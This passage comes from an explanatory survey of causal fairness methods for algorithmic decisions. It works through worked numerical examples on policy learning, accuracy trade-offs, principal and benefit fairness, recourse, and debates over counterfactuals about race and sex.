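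Old records may contain past discrimination, and a new policy may add more. The method tries to deal with both.

1. **Estimate the unfair effects.** Use a weighting estimator that needs only a model of race and a model of the family facts.
2. **Adjust those two models.** Find the versions that fit the data best while keeping the estimated unfair effects at or near zero. Leave the models of decisions and outcomes alone.
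3. **Search for the best policy.** In the adjusted distribution, estimate the value of each action for each kind of case and choose the better one. If there are several decisions in sequence, start from the last and work backwards.
4. **Apply it to new cases.** Ignore the recorded race and family facts, and either average over them or replace them with random draws from the adjusted models.

As in the earlier method, the last step discards useful information about each case.

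The unfair effects do not remain at zero for every outcome, although Nabi and colleagues state a theorem that they do, whatever policy the search chooses. If race directly worsens the result by one unit for every family, their formula gives an unfair effect of one unit however the model distributes race and the family facts. The hotline can remove the influence of race from its own decisions, but it may not be able to offset what other institutions do.

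Two search methods were tested on 5,000 simulated records with two decisions in sequence. The policy already in the data gave an average outcome of 4.8. The best unconstrained policies gave 7.2 and 7.6, and the best fair ones gave 6.1 and 6.3. The fair policies kept a little over half of the improvement that the unconstrained policies achieved.

Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, assuming that courts detained everyone with a risk score of at least 7. They gave a value of 1 to releasing someone who does not reoffend, −1 to detaining anyone, and −θ to releasing someone who reoffends. For a defendant with probability p of reoffending, release is better if

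(1 − p) − θp > −1, or p < 2/(1 + θ)

With θ = 2, this means releasing anyone whose risk is below 67%, and with θ = 3, anyone whose risk is below 50%. Both the fair and the unconstrained policy detained fewer people than the scores implied when θ was between 2 and 3, and more when it was above 3. For most values of θ, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap in detention than the unconstrained one, but it did not close the gap. Nabi and colleagues chose the values of θ only for illustration.

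### The accuracy cost of each path

A single figure for the cost of fairness does not show which constraint is expensive. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide the loss of accuracy among the causal paths. Their introductory example is linear, and the version below uses invented numbers:

M = 2A + e₁

Y = 2A + M + e₂

A is a fair coin, and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer predicts Y from A and M, removing some of the effects of A and leaving the others unchanged.

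| Effects removed | Prediction, apart from a constant | Mean squared error | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2A + M | 1 | 4 |
| Direct | M | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect | 2A | 3 | 2 |
| Both | None | 6 | 0 |

(The original example has no constant term, and its printed formula for removing both effects contains half the correct cross term.)

Removing the direct effect adds 1 to the error if it is removed first and 3 if it is removed second. Removing the indirect effect adds 2 if it is removed first and 4 if it is removed second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders, which gives 2 for the direct path and 3 for the indirect one. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. They then divide each path's reduction in the gap by its added error. Each path accounts for two units of the gap, so the ratio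 is 1 for the direct path and 2/3 for the indirect path.

Requiring the direct and indirect effects to both be zero also increases prediction error more than requiring only their sum to be zero. The predictor M − 2A equals e₁, so changing A changes nobody's prediction. With the right constant, its error is 5, compared with 6 when both effects must be zero. Like the adjusted-score policy, it has a direct effect that cancels the indirect one, so it is counterfactually fair but unacceptable to anyone who forbids direct use of A.

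Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to several real datasets and concluded that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Other researchers have found little or no conflict between fairness and accuracy, but they often tested for equalised odds or calibration. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, so meeting that test may reduce accuracy only slightly when the data allow good predictions. However, a perfect predictor fails counterfactual fairness if the protected attribute affects the outcome.

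These losses of accuracy could matter in court, where an employer may defend a practice by showing that any less discriminatory alternative would work less well. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as support for such a defence. In the linear example, an employer defending its direct use of A could put the loss from giving it up at 1 if the indirect effect remains, 3 if the indirect effect has already been removed, or 2 if the court averages over both orders of removal.

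## Fair decisions and fair outcomes

The tests so far compare predictions or decisions, but people also care about what happens to them afterwards. A decision that treats two groups alike can widen the gap between their outcomes if it helps one group more. In an invented example, a public lender can fund half the small businesses that apply. The applicants are split equally between the two groups, and nothing confounds A. The table gives the share of businesses that stay open for two years.

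| | Without a loan | With a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% |

A loan raises the survival rate by 10 points in group 0 and 30 points in group 1, perhaps because suppliers and customers favour owners from group 1. The lender currently funds 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 38% of businesses in group 0 survive, and 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56% in group 1. The effect of A on survival is 18 points.

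Suppose a court orders the lender to ignore A, and the lender then funds half of each group. Survival rates become 35% and 65%. Removing A's effect on loans widens its effect on survival to 30 points, although more businesses survive overall (50 in a hundred instead of 47). If the lender had originally favoured group 1 in the same proportions, the order would have narrowed the gap from 42 points to 30, leaving most of it in place.

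### When one policy can satisfy both

Bian and colleagues call the two requirements action fairness and outcome fairness. In its counterfactual version, action fairness is counterfactual fairness applied to the decision. Outcome fairness makes the same demand of the expected outcome. If a person's file is x with her actual value a, and would have been x′ with the other value a′, the policy must give

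E[Y | a, x] = E[Y | a′, x′]

They also define versions that compare different people with the same file, so x is the same on both sides of the comparison. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) suggests that action fairness suits cases where the aim is to give people an equal opportunity to get a beneficial treatment.

Outcome fairness may be impossible because the lender controls its loans but not its borrowers' customers. The conditions that Bian and colleagues give for it amount to requiring that the ranges of results a policy can produce for each group overlap. The lender can bring the survival rate to between 30% and 40% in group 0 and between 50% and 80% in group 1. These ranges don't overlap, so no policy is outcome fair. If a loan raised survival in group 0 to 60%, the lender could fund five sixths of group 0 and one sixth of group 1, and 55% of businesses would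 survive in each, but these unequal funding rates would fail action fairness.

*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) has a looser requirement, which caps how much A may improve anyone's expected outcome. With the original figures and a cap of 20 points, a lender that uses all its funds could support at most a quarter of group 1.

To satisfy both requirements, the policy must give a person the same chance p of a loan whatever her A. Let g₁ be the effect of A on her chance of success if she gets the loan, and g₀ the effect if she doesn't. Outcome fairness then requires

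p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₀ = 0, or p = g₀/(g₀ − g₁)

This gives a probability between 0 and 1 only if g₀ and g₁ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. At this lender they are 20 and 40 points, so no doubly fair policy exists. If g₁ were −10 points, p would have to be 2/3. Bian and colleagues conclude that a policy fair in both counterfactual senses is either unique or does not exist, unless A affects the outcome under neither decision, in which case any equal chance is fair in both senses.

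When only one policy is doubly fair, the decision-maker can't choose among fair policies to improve outcomes. Suppose that 50% of businesses in group 0 and 70% in group 1 survive without a loan, but that with a loan, repayments reduce survival to 40% and 30%. Again g₀ is 20 and g₁ is −10. The only doubly fair policy lends to two thirds of applicants, and about 43% of businesses survive in each group. More businesses in both groups would survive if the lender made no loans.

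Since exact double fairness is rare, Bian and colleagues look for a compromise. They use two measures of unfairness, one for the chance of the decision and one for the expected outcome. Each is the average squared difference between a person's value and that of their counterfactual self. They then choose the policy with the best results among those that no other policy beats on both measures.

One application concerns 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme. The protected attribute A is gender, and the outcome is whether a student later worked in a start-up. The best unconstrained policy was to admit everyone, so admissions were capped at 179, the number of places the programme had filled.

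| Policy chosen for | Share expected to work in start-ups | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results only | 23% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Action fairness | 16% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Outcome fairness | 18% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Double fairness | 22% | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The double-fairness policy is only one point short of the best result, but the policy chosen for action fairness alone is fairer on both measures. By the method's definition, that should have ruled out the double-fairness policy. It was probably accepted because the search allows some slack for estimation error. The table also has no margins of error, which matters with so few students.

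Bian and colleagues' other application, to 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, is closer to the lender's problem. Enforcing action fairness alone left outcome unfairness at 0.49, compared with 0.12 under the double method. But the data contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them with a formula that included a surcharge for gender.

### People who would respond alike

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, base their fairness test on how a decision affects people. The test requires that people who would respond to the decision in the same way have the same chance of receiving it in every group. When a judge decides whether to detain or release arrestees before trial, the arrestees fall into four response types. The figures are from their example.

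| Would commit a new crime | First group | Second group | Share detained in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Only if released | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Only if detained | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| In neither case | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge meets the fairness criterion despite detaining 50% of the first group and 44% of the second, because the first group has more people who would offend whether detained or released.

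A decision rule can satisfy either principal fairness or counterfactual fairness and fail the other. In another of their examples, arrestees have a score between 0 and 1, members of group 1 tend to score higher, and neither the score nor the group is related to response type. A judge who detains people in group 1 who score above 0.8 and people in group 0 who score above 0.4 detains 36% of each group, which satisfies principal fairness. But this judge fails counterfactual fairness, because they would detain 20% of arrestees if all of them belonged to group 1 and 60% if all belonged to group 0. A judge who ignored the group and used 0.4 for everyone would satisfy counterfactual fairness but fail principal fairness, because they would detain 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0.

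A person's response type consists of two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Averages don't reveal it, for the same reason that they gave only bounds on individual effects of A. If 40% of similar arrestees offend when released and 20% when detained, detention may prevent crimes by 20% of them and provoke none, or it may prevent crimes by 40% and provoke crimes by another 20%.

Imai and Jiang can estimate their criterion by assuming that detention never provokes a crime and that the records contain everything the judge used. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies the criterion to judges who do or don't receive a risk score, to test whether the score narrows the gap between groups within each type. Each individual has a type, but Imai and Jiang stress that the test is about groups and has no version for one person. The definitions covered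 by the domination theorem include a conditional form of the criterion.

### Deciding by expected benefit

Doctors can't see response types either, so Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, base decisions on expected benefit. In their example, a hospital decides which cancer patients should have surgery. Half the patients are men, and severity W runs from 0 to 1. The chance of surviving two years is

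without surgery: 0.5 − W/5

with surgery: 0.5 − W/5 + W/3

The benefit is W/3 for both men and women. Three quarters of the men have a severity above 1/2, compared with a quarter of the women. The hospital can operate on half its patients and chooses those with a severity above 1/2.

This policy fails principal fairness. Doctors operate on 7/8 of the men whom surgery would save but only half of such women, because more of those women have milder disease. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the doctors cannot identify these patients. As with the arrestees, the records show only the benefit, which equals the share of patients helped minus the share harmed.

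They therefore propose benefit fairness, which requires men and women with the same expected benefit to have the same chance of treatment. The hospital ranks patients by expected benefit, treats them in order until the places run out, and holds a lottery among those tied at the cut-off. No policy with the same number of places is expected to save more people, because each operation raises the expected number of survivors by that patient's expected benefit.

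However, the test's reliability depends on the hospital's records. If the hospital recorded sex but not severity, the expected benefit would be 2/9 for every man and 1/9 for every woman. The hospital could then operate on all the men and none of the women. No man would have the same expected benefit as any woman, so the policy would pass the test.

### When the benefit itself is unfair

The sickest-first policy gives men surgery 50 percentage points more often than women, entirely through severity. Plečko and Bareinboim next ask where that difference comes from. In their story, women attend regular screening, so doctors find their cancers earlier. If the hospital considers this path unfair, it can replace each woman's benefit with the benefit she would have had as a man. They assume that she would have kept her rank, so a woman with severity W would have had

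√(1 − (1 − W)²)

A woman at 0.4 would have been at 0.8, and her benefit would have been 27 points instead of 13. Ranking by adjusted benefit gives surgery to half of each sex, namely men above about 0.71 and women above 0.29. (The paper prints a benefit cut-off of 1/4, which would leave an eighth of the places empty. The cut-off that fills them is about 0.236.)

The hospital could instead use the actual benefits and cap the gap between men's and women's treatment rates. With a cap of 20 percentage points, it would operate on 60% of the men and 40% of the women. With a cap of zero, it would choose the same patients as under the adjusted ranking, since the adjustment never reorders patients of the same sex.

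The adjustment is hard to defend in this story. The men are sicker because doctors found their cancers late, and the adjustment moves places from them to women who would gain less. It would make more sense if the hospital had denied one sex something that made treatment work better, such as follow-up care.

Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston, 10.6% of whom received mechanical ventilation. Doctors ventilated men 2.2 percentage points more often than women, and 1.6 of those points were a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely to receive ventilation at every level of estimated benefit. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit would cut the gap to 0.9 points, and removing the direct effect of sex on the benefit would cut it to 0.7. But "benefit" means better blood oxygen within three hours, and the estimate relies on a few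 recorded measurements. Doctors may have had good reasons for ventilating that the data don't contain.

### Harm along one path

Two groups can benefit equally on average but face different risks. For example, a loan might raise the business survival rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, but save 10% of businesses and ruin none in the first group, while saving 40% and ruining 30% in the second. Benefit fairness does not distinguish between these cases, though members of the second group might well want to know about the risk of ruin.

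To count such losses along each path, Yan and colleagues use the earlier nested counterfactuals with the decision D in place of A. The share harmed directly is

P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))

If the treatment is a cancer drug and the mediator is its side effects, the drug directly harms patients who would do worse on it even if their side effects stayed as they would have been without it. A patient is harmed through the mediator if Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(1, M(0)). In one simulation, the average direct effect was positive, yet the treatment directly harmed 41% of people. Only 22% were worse off overall, because gains through the mediator made up for many of the direct losses.

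Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier research had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer worsened the mental health of between 32% and 46% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty is 4% to 94%, which is too wide to be very informative.

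The first range depends on the estimator, and a simpler one gives a lower end of 12%. Any worsening, however slight, also counts as harm. The experiment randomised the vouchers but not the neighbourhoods, so splitting the harm by path relies on the usual mediation assumptions.

Harm in this sense depends on what the decision does to a person, and its definition doesn't involve the protected attribute. To test fairness with this definition, an auditor would have to compare the share of people harmed in each group, but the ranges for those shares may be too wide to compare.

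### What a rejected person must change

A rejected applicant may also want to know what she would have to do to be accepted. Computer scientists call this recourse, and measure its cost by the least effort that would reverse the decision. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, calculate that effort in a causal model, because changing one thing changes others. A higher income, for example, also raises savings. They define fairness at two levels:

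- **Group level:** the average cost among rejected people is the same in each group.
- **Individual level:** each person's cost would be the same had A been different.

A counterfactually fair decision can still lead to unfair outcomes for both individuals and groups. In one example, a bank approves a credit card if an applicant's income X, measured from the average, is above zero. Income is X = (2 − A)U, where A is the protected attribute (0 or 1) and U is a background factor that A doesn't affect. Changing A never changes the sign of X, so the decision stays the same. But a rejected applicant with U = −1 is two units below the cutoff in group 0 and would be only one unit below it in group 1. The average shortfall among rejected applicants is also twice as large in group 0.

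Equal average costs don't guarantee equal costs for each person either, for the same reason as with decisions. The paper proves this with a version of the coin that reverses everyone's result.

A lender can equalise individual costs by using only variables that A does not cause, if the available actions and their costs don't depend on A. That condition fails if, for example, women with small children find it harder to work extra hours. In one simulation, restricting the variables in this way cut accuracy from 87% to 65%. Adding the true unobserved factors, which no real lender has, restored the accuracy.

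Von Kügelgen and colleagues also compared recourse for people in the Adult income data with recourse for their counterfactual selves. The largest difference was for an older woman from outside the United States. To be classed as a high earner, she would have to work 92 hours a week instead of 25, a distance of 67. If she were an older American man, she would need a professional degree instead, a distance of 5.5. These distances are in the data's own units, so one extra hour a week counts as much as one step up in education. Some people might find the degree harder to get than the extra hours.

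In the credit-card example, the bank could equalise the costs only by approving everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidising the poorest members of group 0 instead, which would move the expense from the bank to the public.

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) also points out that recourse can burden one group more than another even when it is equally hard for every rejected person. If recourse takes each rejected person 10 weeks, but a lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of another, the groups average 6 and 2 weeks per applicant. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) adds that the suggested actions should work for similar shares of each group and give each group the same number of options. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) raises the more basic objection that what recourse requires changes whenever the lender changes its model,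 whereas a person's effort depends only on their own history. Measures of recourse also give no credit to applicants who have already overcome a great deal.

### The surgery patients under each test

The cancer example can illustrate most of these criteria. The table also includes a lottery that gives every patient a 60% chance of surgery. The first two tests are the counterfactual versions, in which the path through severity counts as unfair.

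| | Sickest first | Adjusted benefit | 60% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, men and women | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% | 60% and 60% |
| Survival, men and women | 56% and 49% | 51% and 52% | 50% and 50% |
| Lives saved per 100 patients | 12.5 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Action fairness | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Outcome fairness | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Principal fairness | Fails | Fails | Passes |
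| Benefit fairness | Passes | Passes only with adjusted benefits | Passes |

The lottery passes every test because a 60% chance of surgery raises a patient's chance of survival by 0.6 × W/3 = W/5, which offsets the reduction from the illness. Every patient then has a 50% chance of surviving, whatever their severity or sex. The lottery is also the only doubly fair policy, by the formula for p. The hospital cannot adopt it because it has places for only half its patients. Even with the extra places, the lottery would save fewer people than operating on the sickest half.

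Under the sickest-first policy, the woman with a severity of 0.4 has no surgery and a 42% chance of surviving. As a man she would have been sicker, but would have had surgery and a 61% chance. She has a complaint under both counterfactual tests if the path through severity is unfair, and under neither if it is permissible. She has no complaint under benefit fairness, because the hospital would also turn away a man at 0.4. She has none as an individual under principal fairness, and in any case she doesn't know whether surgery would save her. Recourse doesn't help her, because she could qualify only by getting sicker.

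## What it means to suppose a person's race or sex different

The rejected applicant's complaint depends on what would have happened if she had been a man, and the regulator's figure of 40 points is an average over many such hypothetical cases. The hiring model represents this change by replacing A = 0 with A = 1. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that this replacement has a clear meaning for a real person. If they are right, the calculations based on it have no clear meaning either.

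### The objection

The objection starts from the idea that a causal effect needs a definable change. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland put this as "no causation without manipulation". Pearl does not require that anybody could actually make the change, but his models have to be modular, meaning that setting one variable leaves all the other equations as they were. In the hiring model, giving women the extra point that men get without changing the equation for training relies on modularity.

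Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that race and sex are not modular. They distinguish causes from constituents. A cause comes before its effect and exists apart from it, as a thrown rock exists apart from the window it breaks. A constituent is part of what makes a thing what it is. Hydrogen atoms are constituents of a water molecule, not causes of it, and removing one leaves a hydroxide ion, which is a different substance.

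Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. In it, a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and belief in papal infallibility, and an analyst wants to measure the effect of being Catholic that bypasses all three. They think this effect has no clear meaning, because such beliefs and practices make Catholicism the religion it is. They make the same argument about sex in Berkeley admissions. More men than women apply to study maths, and people associate maths with men. A causal graph represents these patterns as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think they are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so an analyst who changes the patterns may also change the category.

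Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an example about earlobes to argue that sex is more than a bodily trait. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. It would become one if schools and employers had long steered people with attached earlobes away from maths. The wrong of discrimination therefore depends on the wider social pattern, which causal graphs separate from sex and treat as an effect of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for dividing the effect of sex into direct and indirect parts. They prefer to diagram the social facts that make up a category and ask how its meaning would change if those facts changed.

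The earlobe example explains well why the law protects sex and not earlobes. But we could still find out whether the officer is rejecting people for their earlobes by sending the same application twice with different photographs.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race is needed for counterfactual fairness. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is no race to change. Constructivists hold that history and political power created races, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this concept of race serves the fight against injustice and arguably can't be varied separately from that purpose. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They dismiss constructivism too quickly, because law and politics created citizenship too, and we can still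 ask whether a person would have got a job if she had been a citizen.

Their other argument is harder to answer. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, the claim that a lender would have accepted Nora if she had not been Latina is true if the lender accepts her in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she isn't Latina. Suppose the lender ignores race and requires an income of $60,000, and Nora earns $40,000. In a world where she isn't Latina but has the same income, the lender still refuses. In a world where she has also had a career free of discrimination, she might earn $60,000 and get the loan. Similarity alone doesn't determine which world to use. If the causal graph has an arrow from race to income, counterfactual fairness uses the world in which her income changes. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that the choice of arrows reflects the modeller's standpoint. They ask designers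 to state which conception of race they are using and which worlds they are comparing.

Courts face the same ambiguity. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, but not if he had been a woman married to a woman. The choice between these comparisons depends on what the law means by sex and why it protects people on that basis, not on any further fact about the employee.

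### Replacing one large change with smaller ones

Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on A as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For the rejected applicant, these might include putting a man's name on her form and giving her different advice at school. Weinberger points out that the problem is often too many possible interventions, with different effects. The rejected applicant, for example, gets the job only if her training changes as well as the form. The shorthand is therefore useful only if the analyst says which interventions it stands for.

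Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, define race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can manipulate. Under this definition, the narrower changes are changes to parts of race. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a list of examples: skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow recommend two research designs. In one, researchers expose people to a racial cue and measure their response. In the other, they compare members of the same group who differ in one element, such as Black families living in different neighbourhoods.

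The political scientist Tom Pepinsky endorses the approach but suspects, in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), that researchers who use it manipulate the conditions under which people encounter race, not race or its elements. Weinberger adds that the bundle theory doesn't explain which elements belong in the bundle. This matters most for the second design. Comparing Black families in two neighbourhoods measures an effect of neighbourhood, and calling it part of the effect of race requires explaining how the two are connected.

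VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, interpret racial gaps without any hypothetical change to race. One way to do this is to ask how much of a gap would remain if the groups had the same economic circumstances. Suppose 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have low incomes, and a bank approves loans at these invented rates:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 60% |
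| Group 1 | 30% | 70% |

The bank approves 32% of group 0 and 58% of group 1, a gap of 26 points. If group 0 had the same incomes as group 1, and its approval rates at each income stayed the same, the bank would approve 48% of group 0. Equalising incomes would remove 16 points of the gap and leave 10. The mediation formula also gives a direct effect of 10 points, but this interpretation only requires supposing that people's incomes are different, not their race. VanderWeele and Robinson note that the meaning of the remaining gap depends on whether the analyst adjusts for circumstances early or later in life.

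Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object to questions of this form. If Black and white families had equal incomes, race might mean something else, and we might learn little from the answer about discrimination in our own world. The bank's staff might no longer treat the groups differently if they had grown up in such a world, so the remaining ten points could shrink. This is a good reason not to use the figures to forecast the results of a sweeping reform, but a weaker reason not to use them for a small programme that raises a few hundred applicants' incomes and leaves the rest of society much as it was.

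### Names on job applications

In another reply, *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying the effect of a decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex. The treatment then occurs at a definite time, when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. The person's schooling and work experience come earlier, so the analyst can hold them fixed.

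Researchers can change how employers perceive job applicants by changing the names on their applications. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned stereotypically white or Black names to fictitious résumés and sent them to employers. As Weinberger describes, they chose the names using birth certificates, then surveyed people to check how the names were perceived. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names but which respondents did not perceive as Black. The names affected applicants' chances of a callback.

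The survey also helps answer Kasirzadeh and Smart, who reject the appeal to perceived race because people don't agree on what race is. The experiment only requires employers to associate the names with the intended groups.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, one in each pair with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, nearly three times the rate in the 2004 experiment. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black names, which implies rates of roughly 23% for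 Black names and 25% for white names.

Earlier studies usually found larger proportional gaps. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and that the high overall contact rate may also contribute to the difference. The racial gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, although the data are consistent with every company favouring white names at least slightly. The average sex gap was close to zero, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points because some favoured men and others women.

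In the notation used for mediators, let S be the signal, here the name, and let m be the qualifications on the résumé. The experiment measures the average of

D(S(1), m) − D(S(0), m)

The researchers wrote the qualifications themselves and changed only the name, so they measured a controlled direct effect, averaged over the résumés they chose to send. This is the effect of a signal of race at the moment of decision. It excludes the effects of living as another race, which could have changed an applicant's schooling, address and work history, and whether she applied at all. At the invented firm, changing the names on women's applications would reveal the direct effect of sex but miss the indirect effect through training.

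Weinberger agrees that these experiments manipulate a signal but doesn't think perceived race can replace race in the causal graph. An employer's perception of an applicant today cannot explain how she came to have her qualifications. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether authenticity raises the price, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Buyers respond to the listing as evidence of whether the painting is authentic, just as employers respond to a name as evidence of race.

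The same idea covers some studies in which nobody changes a name. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial mix of drivers whom police stopped by day and by night. They assumed that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, so darkness removes the signal without changing the drivers. A larger disparity by day suggests that officers are using race to decide whom to stop.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept these results and still deny that they isolate race from its social meaning, since an employer may react to everything a name brings to mind. That seems right, but it doesn't prevent a regulator from using the results. Kline and colleagues note that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment under American law, whatever the motive.

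### One decision or a whole life

How much the objection matters depends on the kind of effect.

| | Average over a group | One person |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct effect on a decision** | Researchers can measure it by randomising names | An auditor can measure it by rerunning a program, but not a human decision |
| **Indirect effect through earlier life** | Researchers might estimate it from experiments on separate steps | Someone has to specify the life this person would have led |

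If individual counterfactuals have no meaning, neither does their average. But for a direct effect, researchers can define the average another way, as the difference between two contact rates under random assignment, without saying what any particular applicant would have experienced under the other name. A claim about one person can't be redefined this way, so the objection is usually stronger against individual claims.

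Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept, as an exception, that a single Catholic who rejects the Pope does not change what Catholicism means. Similarly, one more man among the firm's applicants would not change what sex means in society, but a country containing only men would. An average effect is therefore safer as a summary of changing one person at a time than as a prediction about changing everyone at once.

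Indirect effects are harder to define because they begin earlier in a person's life. Weinberger notes that a candidate who was turned down for a job last week is presumably not asking about a whole life as a person of another race, in which she might never have applied. The rejected applicant in the hiring example could ask about a whole life as a man, because schools gave her less training. The answer depends on what about her would have stayed the same. The hiring model holds her unobserved factors fixed, but it doesn't show whether her interest in engineering is one of them or a product of her upbringing as a girl.

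An average indirect effect may be easier to estimate, because parts of the path consist of other people's decisions. For example, suppose teachers receive identical files under boys' and girls' names and recommend an advanced course for 60% of the boys and 50% of the girls. If the pupils follow the advice and the course raises their later chance of being hired by 20 percentage points, this step contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points to the average effect. The calculation assumes that the course helps pupils whose recommendation depended on their sex as much as it helps others. The calculation doesn't identify those pupils, and other steps may depend on this one.

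Even a direct effect can be hard to test cleanly. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many audience members reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that sex made no difference in the real debate, because people may judge the same smile differently in a man and a woman. The producers could have made the actor smile less, but then they would have had to consider adjusting his voice, clothes and posture too. Weinberger concludes that when the list of such signals has no clear end, a claim about the effect of sex no longer has a clear causal meaning. A written application contains few signals, so it allows a much better test than an interview.

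*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail. This is sensible for the effect of race over a whole life, but too cautious for the effect of an applicant's name on whether an employer calls back. Weinberger also warns that, without causal claims about race, the law would lose the distinction between an employer who rejects someone because of race and one who simply dislikes that person. A court could not draw that distinction if changing a person's race meant changing everything about them.

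### Causes above the individual

Some causes of racial inequality lie outside the individual. For example, patients from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to return to hospital after sepsis than patients from richer ones with the same individual risk factors. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (Mhasawade and Chunara, 2021) therefore adds protected attributes at the neighbourhood or society level. In its main example, a neighbourhood's economic status affects local resources, residents' health and how much racial discrimination residents perceive. All of these can affect whether someone smokes, which a health service might want to predict.

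Their test compares a person's actual decision with the one she would have received if she had been treated as advantaged at both levels. In simulations with 2,000 people each, correcting only for the individual attribute left an average difference of 0.7 to 0.9 between actual and counterfactual predictions. Correcting for both levels brought the difference close to zero but lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.5%. Because the counterfactual changed both attributes, correcting for only one was bound to leave some unfairness, and the amount depends on the coefficients invented for the simulations.

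Mhasawade and Chunara also applied the method to the Adult income data, using nationality as the higher-level attribute because the data contain no neighbourhoods. Accuracy was 77.9% with the correction at both levels and 78.9% with a correction for sex alone. The method assumes linear equations and a known causal graph. It also excludes averages such as mean neighbourhood income, because each resident's income helps determine the average, which would create a loop in the graph. This is a serious restriction, since average income is an obvious measure of neighbourhood poverty.

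A neighbourhood is easier to change than a person's race. A city can fund a neighbourhood's clinics, and the Moving to Opportunity programme offered families vouchers to leave theirs. But researchers disagree about where neighbourhood belongs in the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues' example of predicting arrests has an arrow from race to neighbourhood, because housing is segregated. Mhasawade and Chunara draw an arrow from neighbourhood to perceived discrimination, and in the list Wasow quotes, neighbourhood is part of race itself.

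The choice affects what an analyst reports. Suppose the bank's applicants differed in neighbourhood instead of income, with the same approval rates. If race influences where people live, the 16 points that depend on neighbourhood are an indirect effect of race. If neighbourhood instead influences the attribute under study, such as the discrimination a person perceives, those 16 points are due to confounding. If living in a poor neighbourhood is part of what race means, the analyst can't separate the 16 points from the other ten.

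## Whether fairness is owed to persons or to groups

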